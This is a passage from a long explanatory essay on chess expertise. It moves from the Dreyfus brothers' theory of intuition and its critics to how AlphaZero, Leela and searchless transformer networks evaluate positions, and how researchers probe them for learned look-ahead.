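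Dreyfus's best evidence comes from aviation. Instructor pilots taught beginners a rule for the order in which to look at their instruments, and believed that they used it themselves. But when Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight, the instructors did not follow the rule. Their eyes moved differently in different situations, with no apparent rule. This shows that experts can be wrong about how they do something they do every day. It is weaker evidence that the instructors had no rule, because CHREST's simulated eye also takes a different path over every chess position, and explicit tests determine most of that path.

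The brothers also believed that an expert's memory holds a chess position as "an unanalyzable whole". In the five-second experiment of Chassy and colleagues, players had to judge which side stood better. Because this is a judgement about the whole position, the researchers count their results as support for "holistic intuition". But a player could reach such a judgement by combining parts, as template theory proposes, whereas the brothers claim that there are no parts to combine.

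The Dreyfus brothers liked to compare a chess expert with a politician in a receiving line, who recognises thousands of faces while thinking about something else. Gobet and Chassy cite studies of the brain's responses to faces and words as evidence that specialised modules process perception in sequence. If Gobet and Chassy are right, the comparison counts against the brothers' view that expert recognition is holistic, because a face can seem familiar all at once even though the brain took several steps to recognise it.

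### Fast chess while adding numbers

The brothers did carry out one test. Stuart Dreyfus asked Julio Kaplan, an international master and former junior champion, to play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games against a slightly weaker opponent who was also of master strength. The brothers concluded that he could play fluid, coordinated chess without time to see problems or make plans, and in the 1996 paper Hubert Dreyfus added that the play was strategic and long-range.

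The result suggests that a very strong player can choose decent moves with little attention available. Kaplan must have relied mostly on recognition. But the result does not rule out that the adding made him play worse. Gobet and Chassy point out that *Mind over Machine* does not report how much stronger Kaplan was than his opponent, whether he played differently when he was not adding, or how the arrangement affected his opponent. The accounts in the two later papers also omit the score, the number of games and whether Kaplan's sums were right.

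The missing difference in strength between Kaplan and his opponent matters a great deal. Suppose Kaplan was normally 150 Elo points stronger and so could expect to score about 70 percent. If the adding lowered his strength by 100 points, he could still expect to score 57 percent, and an observer could fairly say that he had more than held his own. A 100-point loss is half the difference in strength between a master's play in familiar and unfamiliar openings.

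It is also unclear how much the adding kept Kaplan from calculating moves. An adult can add a small number in less than a second and may be able to think about the board before the next number comes. The opponent presumably also had only five seconds a move, and so had little time to calculate.

In the controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues, described in the previous section, players chose clearly worse moves when a second task occupied their general attention. Gobet and Chassy anticipate the objection that these experiments used tactical positions, while Kaplan may have won by strategic judgement. They answer that tactics become crucial at some point in nearly every game between masters. This is a good answer for whole games, but strategic judgement on its own might still be less affected by distraction than tactics. An experiment that used both kinds of position with the same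 distraction could settle whether it is.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also wrote that excellent players can play at five to ten seconds a move "without any serious degradation in performance". The grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee lost almost twice as much per move in blitz as in slow games, which is evidence against this. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2018) argues from two small studies and players' own reports that players deliberate consciously even in games of one minute a side.

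### Whether the brothers denied that experts calculate

In 2018 Gobet wrote that on the Dreyfus brothers' view experts neither search nor think analytically. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (2018). They pointed to a section of *Mind over Machine* on "deliberative rationality", which is what experts do when they have time to question an intuition. An expert may, for example, try to see the situation from another angle in case the first one was misleading. A chess master may also work through a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus had argued in 1982 that chess is unusual in allowing this, because an imagined position can mean as much to a player as the one on the board.

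Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, quoted other passages from the same book. In one, the brothers write that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving". In another, they warn that conscious calculation makes an expert fall back to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent performer. Gobet concluded that they had contradicted themselves. He added that de Groot's players searched even in a quite ordinary position, where several of them saw similarities to openings they knew.

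Gobet seems to be right about the book. The view that Dreyfus and Rousse defend is more plausible and much closer to template theory, in which players use recognition to find moves to examine and to help judge the resulting positions. The remaining disagreement is about how much calculation adds. Stuart Dreyfus's claim that calculation is not crucial is hard to reconcile with the fact that grandmasters play worse when they have less time.

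### Can masters give reasons?

Hubert Dreyfus thought that a master who could not explain a move might have no reason for it. In 2011 the philosopher Barbara Montero and the chess master Cory Evans argued nearly the opposite. According to Gobet, they held that experts consciously follow rules of thumb and can justify their moves, even those that came to them at once.

Some of these rules are general, such as "control the centre", and they often conflict with one another. Others are very specific. One is that when White plays the minority attack, advancing two pawns against three on the queen's side, in a certain variation of the Queen's Gambit, the queen's rook should go on the b-file and not the c-file. Montero and Evans think that a grandmaster can usually beat weaker players with such rules alone, and that games between grandmasters are decided when someone breaks them. They had learned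 one of their rules from a player whom Julio Kaplan trained in the 1970s. Kaplan, whom the Dreyfus brothers chose to demonstrate intuition, had therefore also taught explicit rules.

Their example of a rational intuition is a player who recognises the Yugoslav Attack in the Dragon Sicilian, a well-known opening, and therefore sees instantly that a sacrifice on the h-file will lead to checkmate, as it does "in those kinds of positions". This is a real reason, and another player could dispute it. But it is incomplete, because a sacrifice that works in most positions of a certain kind fails in some, and the player has to recognise whether this is one of them. The master in the first section, who called the bishop sacrifice the standard one, also gave a reason without explaining how to tell whether the sacrifice would work in that position.

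The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used chess to make a similar point in 1946. He imagined a clever player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart but still plays stupidly. Applying a maxim well takes more than knowing it, and if the missing part were another maxim, the player would need to know how to apply that one too.

The reason a player gives for a move is not always the one that led to it. In the Einstellung experiment, players sincerely said they were looking for a better move while their eyes kept returning to the old one. Gobet's reply to Montero and Evans, *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012), distinguishes making a decision, which draws on tacit knowledge, explicit knowledge and search, from justifying it afterwards, which uses conscious rules and the results of analysis. It argues that both sides of the debate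 are too extreme, because chess expertise depends on both intuition and deliberate search, and perception shapes both.

Gobet's position fits the evidence best, although a middle position can do so more easily because it is compatible with findings from either side. It would be more informative if it predicted which moves a master will be able to explain. Template theory's assumptions about awareness suggest that masters should be able to name the pattern they saw and describe the lines they calculated, but not explain what made them see that pattern.

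### From holograms to neural networks

If experts follow no rules, something else must produce their behaviour. In the first edition of *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus brothers speculated that the brain recognises patterns in the way a hologram stores a picture, with information about every part of the scene spread across the whole recording. They dropped this idea in the preface to the second edition, in 1988, and turned to neural networks.

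Neural networks appealed to Dreyfus and Dreyfus because a network can learn from examples without being given a theory of the subject. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they argue that researchers had abandoned this approach too early. Frank Rosenblatt had built simple learning networks called perceptrons in the 1950s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who also arranged Hubert Dreyfus's chess game, then proved that single-layer networks could not compute certain functions, and suggested without proof that adding layers would not help. By 1970 only a few researchers were still working on networks.

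Networks also seemed to avoid a difficulty in Simon's theory. If a master responds to a position by recalling similar ones, something must determine which positions count as similar, because any two are alike in some respects and different in others. Nobody has to define similarity for a network. Its connections have been adjusted to earlier examples, and two positions count as similar if the network responds to them in the same way.

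Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, used chess to ask whether a trained network had worked out a theory of its subject. Such a network is given only the types and locations of the pieces, but it might learn to detect something more abstract, such as an unbalanced pawn structure. This is hard to establish because a researcher can always invent a name for whatever set of positions activates a given unit, and then say that the unit detects that "feature". Dreyfus therefore proposed a stricter test, in which researchers train several networks on the same task from different starting connections and see whether all of them arrive at equivalent features.

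Researchers had looked for such features in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, and found none that were consistent from one training run to another. Dreyfus took this as support for the view that a skill requires no theory. One pronunciation network is weak evidence about skill in general, but the test is valuable because it lets researchers check the vague claim that experts follow no rules.

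Dreyfus objected that networks might learn the wrong similarities. He told a story about an army project to train a network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well even on photographs that the researchers had held back, but failed on a new set. The earlier pictures with tanks turned out to come from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers called this story a legend in their other publication of 1992, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The problem is real, though, because detecting shadows fits the training pictures just as well as detecting tanks does, and only someone who already knows what matters can say that the network made a mistake. Designers could rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but Dreyfus argued that the intelligence would then belong to the designers.

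For this reason, he wrote in 1992 that connectionism, the revived interest in networks, was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He was referring to general, human-like intelligence. In the same year, Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that they saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks could not succeed in chess, where biological needs and social behaviour matter little. But they expected immense practical difficulties, because they thought a network would have to acquire a learner's concepts, such as a weak king's side, before experience could make it an expert.

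Dreyfus also wrote favorably about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions instead of from a teacher's examples. A backgammon program had learned this way, playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself until it was as good as a good human tournament player. He thought this resembled human skill, because experts can often tell how good a situation is without knowing how. But he believed that reinforcement learning also needed a way to deal with situations unlike those in training and to pick out what was relevant in them, and that nobody knew how to provide either.

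Dreyfus revisited his 1992 verdict in 1996, when he wrote that a large enough network should be able to distinguish the roughly 50,000 types of position that a grandmaster knows. In 2002 he added a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how animals' brains respond to familiar stimuli. In Freeman's theory, learning shapes a landscape of possible brain states whose valleys are low-energy states. A perception puts the animal's brain somewhere on this landscape, and brain activity then tends to move downhill, as a river does, without any representation of the lowest point. Dreyfus suggested that a tennis player feels this movement as the pull towards a better grip. That would give Merleau-Ponty's idea a possible mechanism, but Dreyfus reports no measurements from tennis or chess players to support it.

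### Does a chess player need a body?

Dreyfus distinguished three ways in which skills depend on the body, using a chair as his example. People respond to a chair as something to sit on because their knees bend the right way, unlike a flamingo's. They must also have learned to sit, and they must come from a culture in which people sit on chairs, unlike that of traditional Japan. Koloskov (2021), in *The Temporality of Maximal Grip*, objects that Dreyfus treats the body as a fixed condition of experience, while for Merleau-Ponty it is also part of what people experience.

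Dreyfus accepted that chess does not require a human body. He wrote that a being without a body could master the game by playing on an imagined board. It would need only some way to perceive or imagine positions and some way to change them. He called this an "attenuated, but still important" kind of embodiment. It is very attenuated, because anything that takes in a position and makes a move seems to meet those two conditions. Dreyfus would have added that the being must also feel drawn to respond to the position, but that is a claim about experience, not about having a body.

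Human play supports the concession. Masters can play without seeing or touching a board, by announcing their moves. Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' errors in rapid games played with and without sight of the board, and found no reliable difference. In 1965 the American government would not let Bobby Fischer travel to a tournament in Havana, so he played from a club in New York and tied for second place. The organisers relayed the moves by teleprinter, and someone else moved the pieces in Havana, where skill in handling them made no difference to the games.

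A chess player can decide on a move completely before anyone touches a piece, whereas in surgery and violin making the next decision depends on what the hands feel. A surgeon could not operate by dictating instructions to a novice, because the novice would lack the control to make the cuts and the surgeon would not feel how the tissue resists. A violin maker, who flexes a thin plate of wood to judge where to remove a little more, could not work by dictation either.

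Even in surgery, we can find out which of the body's contributions matter. For more than twenty years, the most widely used surgical robots gave surgeons almost no sense of touch, so surgeons learned to judge the tension on a thread by watching how the tissue moved. They still needed skilled hands, but vision could replace some of the touch that seems essential to the work.

### What depends on the body and what on society

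In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separates tacit knowledge that depends on the body from tacit knowledge that depends on society. Balancing on a bicycle takes the bodily kind. Scientists can state a rule for it, but a rider's brain is too slow to apply the rule before the bicycle falls over. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, the bicycle would fall slowly enough for a rider to follow written instructions. Riding in traffic takes social knowledge, because it depends on conventions about who gives way to whom. These conventions differ between places and keep changing, and people learn them by living among others who follow them.

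By this reasoning, a chess master's intuition is mostly of the first kind. Minimax is an explicit rule, and anyone who could apply it to the end of the game would play perfectly. No human brain is fast enough, so people rely on recognition. Collins and Dreyfus disagree less about chess than about what counts as embodied. Collins can call this knowledge bodily because he counts the brain as part of the body. Dreyfus thought that calling a skill embodied merely because it changes the brain would make the idea trivial, since a computer program needs chips too.

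Chess skill also depends partly on society. Dreyfus noted that a grandmaster's responses incorporate a tradition, because they come from studying other people's games. A player also needs social knowledge to judge when a draw offer would be rude or when an opponent is bluffing. But the rules are the same everywhere, and a forced checkmate works whatever the local customs are. Chess skill therefore depends much less on society than driving does, let alone conversation.

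### Which similarities people notice

The embodiment claim is most plausible for chess as a claim about which similarities people notice. Dreyfus thought that people generalise in similar ways because their brains have the same built-in structure, their bodies determine what they encounter early and often, and their bodily needs determine what counts as success. In chess, the game mostly determines the last two of these, since every learner sees the same 64 squares and the rules define success. The body's remaining contribution is the perceptual and emotional capacities that players bring to the board.

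Some evidence suggests that the body matters less than Dreyfus expected. He wrote that people normally see mirror images as similar because of their bodies, and that a system which always treated them as different would seem stupid. Yet chess players remember positions noticeably less well when left and right are swapped. They have learned patterns for particular squares, which makes sense in a game where the king starts on one side of the centre. Practice can evidently override a bodily sense of symmetry, at least in part.

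Other evidence favours the claim. In experiments by Robbins and colleagues, a spatial task interfered with players' thinking and a verbal one did not. Chess apparently uses some of the mental resources that people use to guide movements in space. This evidence is about how humans think of the board, and another kind of player might represent it differently and play just as well.

Emotion may be the body's most important contribution to expert skill. Gobet complains that neither Dreyfus nor Montero and Evans took it seriously enough. This is a little unfair to Dreyfus, who made emotional involvement a condition of becoming proficient. Gobet and Chassy propose that patterns become linked to feelings, and that the emotional response changes the state of the body. They expect these responses to vary a great deal between people, partly because people have learned from different games.

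Some evidence suggests that players' bodies respond in this way. In 2012 Leone and colleagues reported that players' heart rates before a move differed according to whether they were forming a plan, calculating variations or about to blunder. A rising pulse might be a warning that the player fails to heed, or just a reflection of the difficulty that leads to the blunder. To find out which, researchers would have to alter the bodily signal and see whether the player chose a different move.

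## How neural networks learn to judge a position

The Dreyfus brothers had expected that a neural network would need the concepts a learner uses before experience could make it an expert at chess. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program whose neural network had started from random weights, beat Stockfish. Paul Smolensky and John Hopfield, two theorists of the mind, had sketched much of AlphaZero's design years earlier.

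### Intuition without hidden rules

In 1988 Smolensky divided thinking between a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows instructions one at a time, and an "intuitive processor", which he thought handled perception, fluent speech, practised movement and a good player's feel for a game. Explicit rules have three advantages that an expert's intuition lacks: many people can learn them, different people who apply them get the same answer, and a beginner can start from them with almost no experience.

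Many researchers, including Feigenbaum, assumed that intuition follows the same kind of rules as conscious reasoning, but outside awareness. Smolensky rejected this assumption because programs built on it were brittle, putting an expert's knowledge into rules seemed impractical in many fields, and it had revealed almost nothing about how the brain stores knowledge. He proposed that intuition is sub-symbolic, so a description in the expert's own terms only approximates the underlying process, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

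Smolensky also suggested how practice turns rules into intuition. Each time a beginner follows a rule, they produce an example of a situation and a suitable response, and learning adjusts the network's weights to connect the two. After enough examples, the network produces the response before the slower process of following rules has retrieved the first one. Smolensky thought people are conscious only of patterns of brain activity that are widespread and fairly long-lasting. A rule must stay in memory while someone follows it, but a direct response needs no such lasting pattern, which would explain why experts are no longer aware of their reasons.

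Smolensky imagined a system for mathematical proofs in which intuition would suggest the steps and explicit rules would check them. But most networks of the time could not follow rules, so they couldn't generate their own training examples, and a person had to supply them.

The physicist Hopfield (2006), in *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits*, applied a similar division of labour to chess. He suggested that a good player has acquired "a non-conscious chess co-processor", a fast pattern recogniser that slower, logical thinking can use repeatedly. When the player imagines a move, the recogniser produces perhaps four reasonable replies. The player considers each reply in turn, and the recogniser produces a few moves against it, which keeps the search small.

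Hopfield expected such a recogniser to make mistakes. He thought the brain's fast circuits use whatever method suits their hardware, even if it is sometimes wrong, and that optical illusions are a symptom of this. He compared the illusions to a program that gives π as 3.142857..., which shows that it is using 22/7. Using the recogniser repeatedly within a slower search can correct some of its errors. Hopfield's own models recalled memories and solved Sudoku puzzles, but he offered no chess data, so his account of chess players is a plausible sketch rather than a finding. The chess programs that came next did have a similar design.

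### From a board to a judgement

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero's network receives a position as 119 grids of eight by eight numbers. Twelve grids show where the pieces are, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Two more show whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these 14 grids for each of the last eight positions, which makes 112. The other seven give the colour to move, the move number, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress, and none of the 119 describes a weak pawn or an exposed king.

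The numbers then pass through many layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, then applies a simple step such as replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a unit has inputs of 1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.4, −0.7 and 0.3. Its total is 0.7, which it passes on. If the last weight were −0.9, the total would be −0.5 and the unit would pass on zero.

Without the further step, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Shannon's evaluation function was such a sum and deducted half a pawn for an isolated pawn in every position. A network with many layers can treat an isolated pawn as a serious weakness in one position and as harmless in another.

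AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each of 4,672 moves, 73 kinds from each of the 64 squares. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value output is one number for the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In this report, "policy network" and "value network" refer to these two functions, although AlphaZero uses a single network for both.

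Many later networks give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If these are 2.2, 76.3 and 21.5 percent, the expected result is 0.022 − 0.215, or about −0.19. The three probabilities are more informative than this single number, which could also describe a position where a draw is unlikely and the player loses somewhat more often than they win.

### How AlphaZero looks ahead

AlphaZero uses its network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search gets its name from older programs that judged positions by playing random games from them, but AlphaZero uses the network's value instead. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position, and the program adds the result to the record of every move along the path. It reverses the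 sign at each ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

At every position along the way, the program follows the move with the highest score on this rule:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total *N*) / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result the search has found so far after the move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Total *N* is the number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant *c* sets how much weight the rule gives to promising moves that the search has tried only a few times. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses 1.5 for a smaller program of the same type.

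Suppose that the search has tried three moves ten times in all. The square root of 10 is about 3.16.

| Move | *P* | *Q* | *N* | Second part of the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 8 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.16 / 9 = 0.32 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 3.16 / 2 = 0.71 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.16 / 2 = 0.24 | 0.64 |

The search tries B next because, although the network rated A higher, B has done slightly better so far and has been tried only once. If the next position after B has a value of −0.15, B's average falls to 0.20 and its score to 0.70, so the search returns to A. If B instead keeps getting 0.55, the search tries it four times in a row before returning to A.

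After the simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often, because the search returns many times only to moves that keep doing well. A move with a high average from only one or two tries may just have been lucky.

### A search that trains its own guide

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. At first its weights were random, so its probabilities and values were useless, and the only reliable information came from the rules, including those that determine who has won. It ran 800 simulations for each move and chose moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them. It also added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it would try moves it would otherwise have neglected.

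Each position from these games then served as a training example with two targets. The policy's target was the share of the simulations that went to each move, and the value's target was the result of the game. AlphaZero adjusted its weights to reduce this quantity:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + a penalty for large weights

Here *z* is the result, *v* is the value the network gave, *π* is a move's share of the simulations and *p* is the probability the network gave that move. Σ sums *π* log *p* over all the moves. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.3 and the search used 480 of its 800 simulations on it. The move's target is 0.6, so training raises its probability in similar positions. If the network valued the position at 0.5 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25, and training lowers the value.

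The adjusted network improves the next searches, which provide better targets. This works only if the search improves on the network's initial output. Braun points out that quick searches that mostly repeat that output provide many positions but little new information, while very deep searches take so long that they provide too few positions.

As in Smolensky's account of practice, a slow, step-by-step process in AlphaZero produces examples, and the network learns from them to give the same answers directly. AlphaZero also fills the gap he noticed, because it creates its own practice from the rules. But its slow process is a tree search that programmers wrote, not advice in words.

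AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training, which would take a person playing one game an hour, day and night, about 5,000 years. The training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 more to adjust the weights.

### Fewer positions, better chosen

During play, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives 60,000 and roughly 60 million for a later match. Stockfish therefore searched about 900 to 1,000 times as many positions a second. The difference is partly due to hardware, because AlphaZero ran its network on special chips while Stockfish used ordinary processors, but AlphaZero also did much more work on each position.

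According to DeepMind's account of the later match, a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the strongest traditional programs tens of millions. At the speeds above, the two machine figures amount to only about a second of search. Each program had three hours per game, so AlphaZero must have searched millions of positions for many of its moves. It was far more selective than Stockfish, but still far less selective than a master.

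Silver and colleagues link this approach to Shannon's proposal for a selective program. The early selective programs discarded moves permanently, but AlphaZero's rule only postpones unlikely ones. With *c* at 1.5, an untried move with a probability of 1 percent gets a bonus of 0.15 after 100 simulations and 1.5 after 10,000, so the search eventually tries it. The network's mistakes therefore do less harm, though the search may still try a good move too late if the network gives it a very low probability.

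AlphaZero also combines the values in its tree differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's alpha-beta search passes a single value back to the first move, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues argue that the errors tend to cancel out when averaged. They note that earlier chess programs that also used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, so the search method alone does not explain AlphaZero's success.

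In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest. In the later one, it won 155 out of 1,000, lost six and drew 839. That score of 57 percent corresponds to an advantage of about 52 Elo points. The result is convincing because the match was so long, but the gap in strength was modest. The opponent was a version of Stockfish that still used hand-written evaluation.

### What remains without the search

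A program that skips the search and plays the move with the highest probability in its policy relies on recognition alone. Braun measured the strength of a network with and without search after training it for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

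In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could learn to play chess without search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute. They converted each score into a chance of winning, so that a one-pawn advantage became 59 percent and a three-pawn advantage 75 percent.

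They then trained a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how much each part of its input should draw on the others. It has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The network receives a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning that Stockfish would give the move. To choose a move, the program repeats this for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest estimate.

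The network solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It was therefore not simply reproducing memorized Stockfish answers.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between their networks and several other programs, including AlphaZero and Leela, with 400 games for each pair.

| Program | Policy alone | Each legal move scored | With search |
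|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, at the speed used for the training scores | – | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela ran only 400 simulations per move in this tournament, which would take AlphaZero about five milliseconds at its match speed. Even so, search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 Elo points over its policy alone, and Leela's by 566. By the Elo formula, a player rated d points higher should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the versions with search should score about 98 percent and 96 percent, respectively, against their policies alone.

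Leela's policy alone was about as strong as the new network, and 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's policy. Recognition had improved a lot since 2017, but a little search still made a very large difference.

The middle column is a borderline case because AlphaZero and Leela made each legal move and evaluated the resulting position, which is a search of one ply. Ruoss and colleagues' network scores each move without receiving the resulting position. Both methods count as searchless here because neither explores a tree of moves and replies.

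### One network, two ratings

The network rated 2299 in this tournament was rated 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. The two ratings come from different pools, and Ruoss and colleagues set the scale of the tournament ratings using the network's results against other programs on Lichess. Within a single pool, a gap that large would mean an expected score of 97 percent for the higher-rated player.

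The paper offers three possible explanations for the gap between the network's ratings against people and against programs. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely. Finally, people tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on.

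Ruoss and colleagues' network is bad at finishing games. When several moves win, it gives them nearly the same score, and it has no memory of which plan it was following. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. Repeatedly switching between winning plans may eventually lead to a draw or even a loss. The researchers reduced the problem by using Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when all of them seemed almost certain to win, so the network did not play entirely without search. They did not measure how much each explanation contributed.

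Ruoss and colleagues described a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level, though only against human opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from ordinary tournaments, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The only published games against a person, apart from online blitz, were five against a player rated 2100.

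Their caution is sensible, especially because blitz favours a player that doesn't calculate. Grandmasters play better with more time but the network would not, so a blitz rating cannot show whether it would match a grandmaster who has time to think.

### Chessformer

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger searchless network with 191 million parameters. Like Ruoss and colleagues' network, it is a transformer, but its design follows the board more closely. It represents the position as 64 squares and, for each square, gathers information from the others in two ways. For a white rook on c1, one part of the network gives extra weight to the squares a rook's move away, while another picks out important pieces. Together they point to a pinned black knight on c5.

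Chessformer's rating is 2374 when it plays the top move from a single pass through the network, and 2466 when it scores the position after each legal move. Monroe and colleagues set the scale by keeping Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at its earlier rating of 2299. At 2374, Chessformer should score about 61 percent against that network, and it needs less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. The ratings have margins of error of nearly 40 points each way. Chessformer's higher rating of 2466 is close to the 2470 that AlphaZero achieved with 400 simulations, but the two figures come from different tournaments.

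Better recognition also helps a program that searches. When the developers replaced an older network in the full Leela program with a Chessformer network of similar size, Leela gained more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks have since finished ahead of Stockfish in three online tournaments, including a knockout in which Leela beat Stockfish in the final.

Some of the clearest examples of what such networks can recognise come from an earlier version. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a game in which Leela, far behind, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break through. Their network gave a 76 percent chance of a draw, in the forecast used as an example above, and put 93 percent on the only move that held the position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still judged that the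 other side was winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. The position resembles the blocked positions Marsland described in 1991.

In another position, the network gave its highest probability, 37 percent, to a pawn move that trapped a white rook. When the researchers removed one white pawn, the move no longer trapped the rook, and its probability fell to about 5 percent. One extra defender similarly changes a master's feel for the bishop sacrifice. The developers chose these examples to show their network at its best, so we can't infer from them how often it finds something Stockfish misses.

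### Recognition distilled from search

All of these networks learned from programs that search. AlphaZero's policy learned from AlphaZero's own searches, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's. Chessformer learned from games in which Leela examined 600 positions for each move. Engineers call this distillation, which means training a network to give in one step the answers that a slower system worked out in many steps before the game began.

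The quality of that earlier search seems to matter more than which network guided it. In early tests, Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer networks on games from two versions of Leela that used different types of network, and the trained networks were almost equally strong.

Searchless play shows that a network can store much of what search finds and apply it to new positions, but not that a player could have become so strong without any search at all. The skill of human masters doesn't show this either, because they also learn from other people's analysis.

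Miłosz and colleagues tested whether a network could improve further without a search to learn from. They had Chessformer play against itself, choosing moves directly from its policy and learning from its own estimates and the results of the games. The best of eight versions gained 17 Elo points, give or take eight, and scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original. Some of that gain was probably luck, because this version was the best of several attempts. The training was short and began with a network that had already learned from search, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a network could learn from scratch without search.

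The additional training helped with puzzles, mainly where the right move was already the network's second or third choice. After it, the network still found none of the solutions to which the original network gave a probability below about 5 percent. A network that learns only from the moves it tries will rarely discover the value of a move it hardly ever plays.

A network can get better at solving puzzles while getting worse at playing games. Miłosz and colleagues trained another version on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle success rate from 93.9 to 96.8 percent. But it lost about 258 Elo points and scored only 22 percent against the original. Puzzles contain a winning move by design, whereas most positions in a game do not, so a network trained only on puzzles may learn to look for winning moves where there are none.

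The original Chessformer's results on forced checkmates show how much a network can do in a single pass. It solved 99.9 percent of mates in one move, 98.8 percent in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, but this only partly explains the decline. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, which the network solves 77.2 percent of the time. If the two sets of puzzles are comparable, it must find the first move about 75 percent of the time, since 0.75 × 0.772 is about 0.58. The same calculation gives about 94 percent for the first move of a mate in three. The network gets worse as the checkmate gets further away, as a player who calculates would, but it finds most of these first moves without examining any future positions.

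## What a network computes when it plays without search

A network that plays without search may do more than recognize patterns. It passes each position through many layers, which amounts to a long calculation. No one programmed the steps, but training might have produced some that work out future moves. Researchers call it look-ahead when information about a later move affects the network's choice of the current one.

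An early hint that a chess network can look ahead without search came from AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained a simple formula to reproduce Stockfish's score for a position from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. The formula's worst errors included 12 positions that it scored far too well for White. In all 12, White could take the black queen during an exchange, so the network's activity apparently already reflected the loss of the queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not have to allow for this, because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network learned to look a little way ahead instead.

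### Disturbing one square at a time

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested directly for look-ahead in Leela's policy network, run without search. Like Chessformer, this network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in each of its 15 layers. Researchers can therefore investigate on which square and in which layer the network stores a piece of information.

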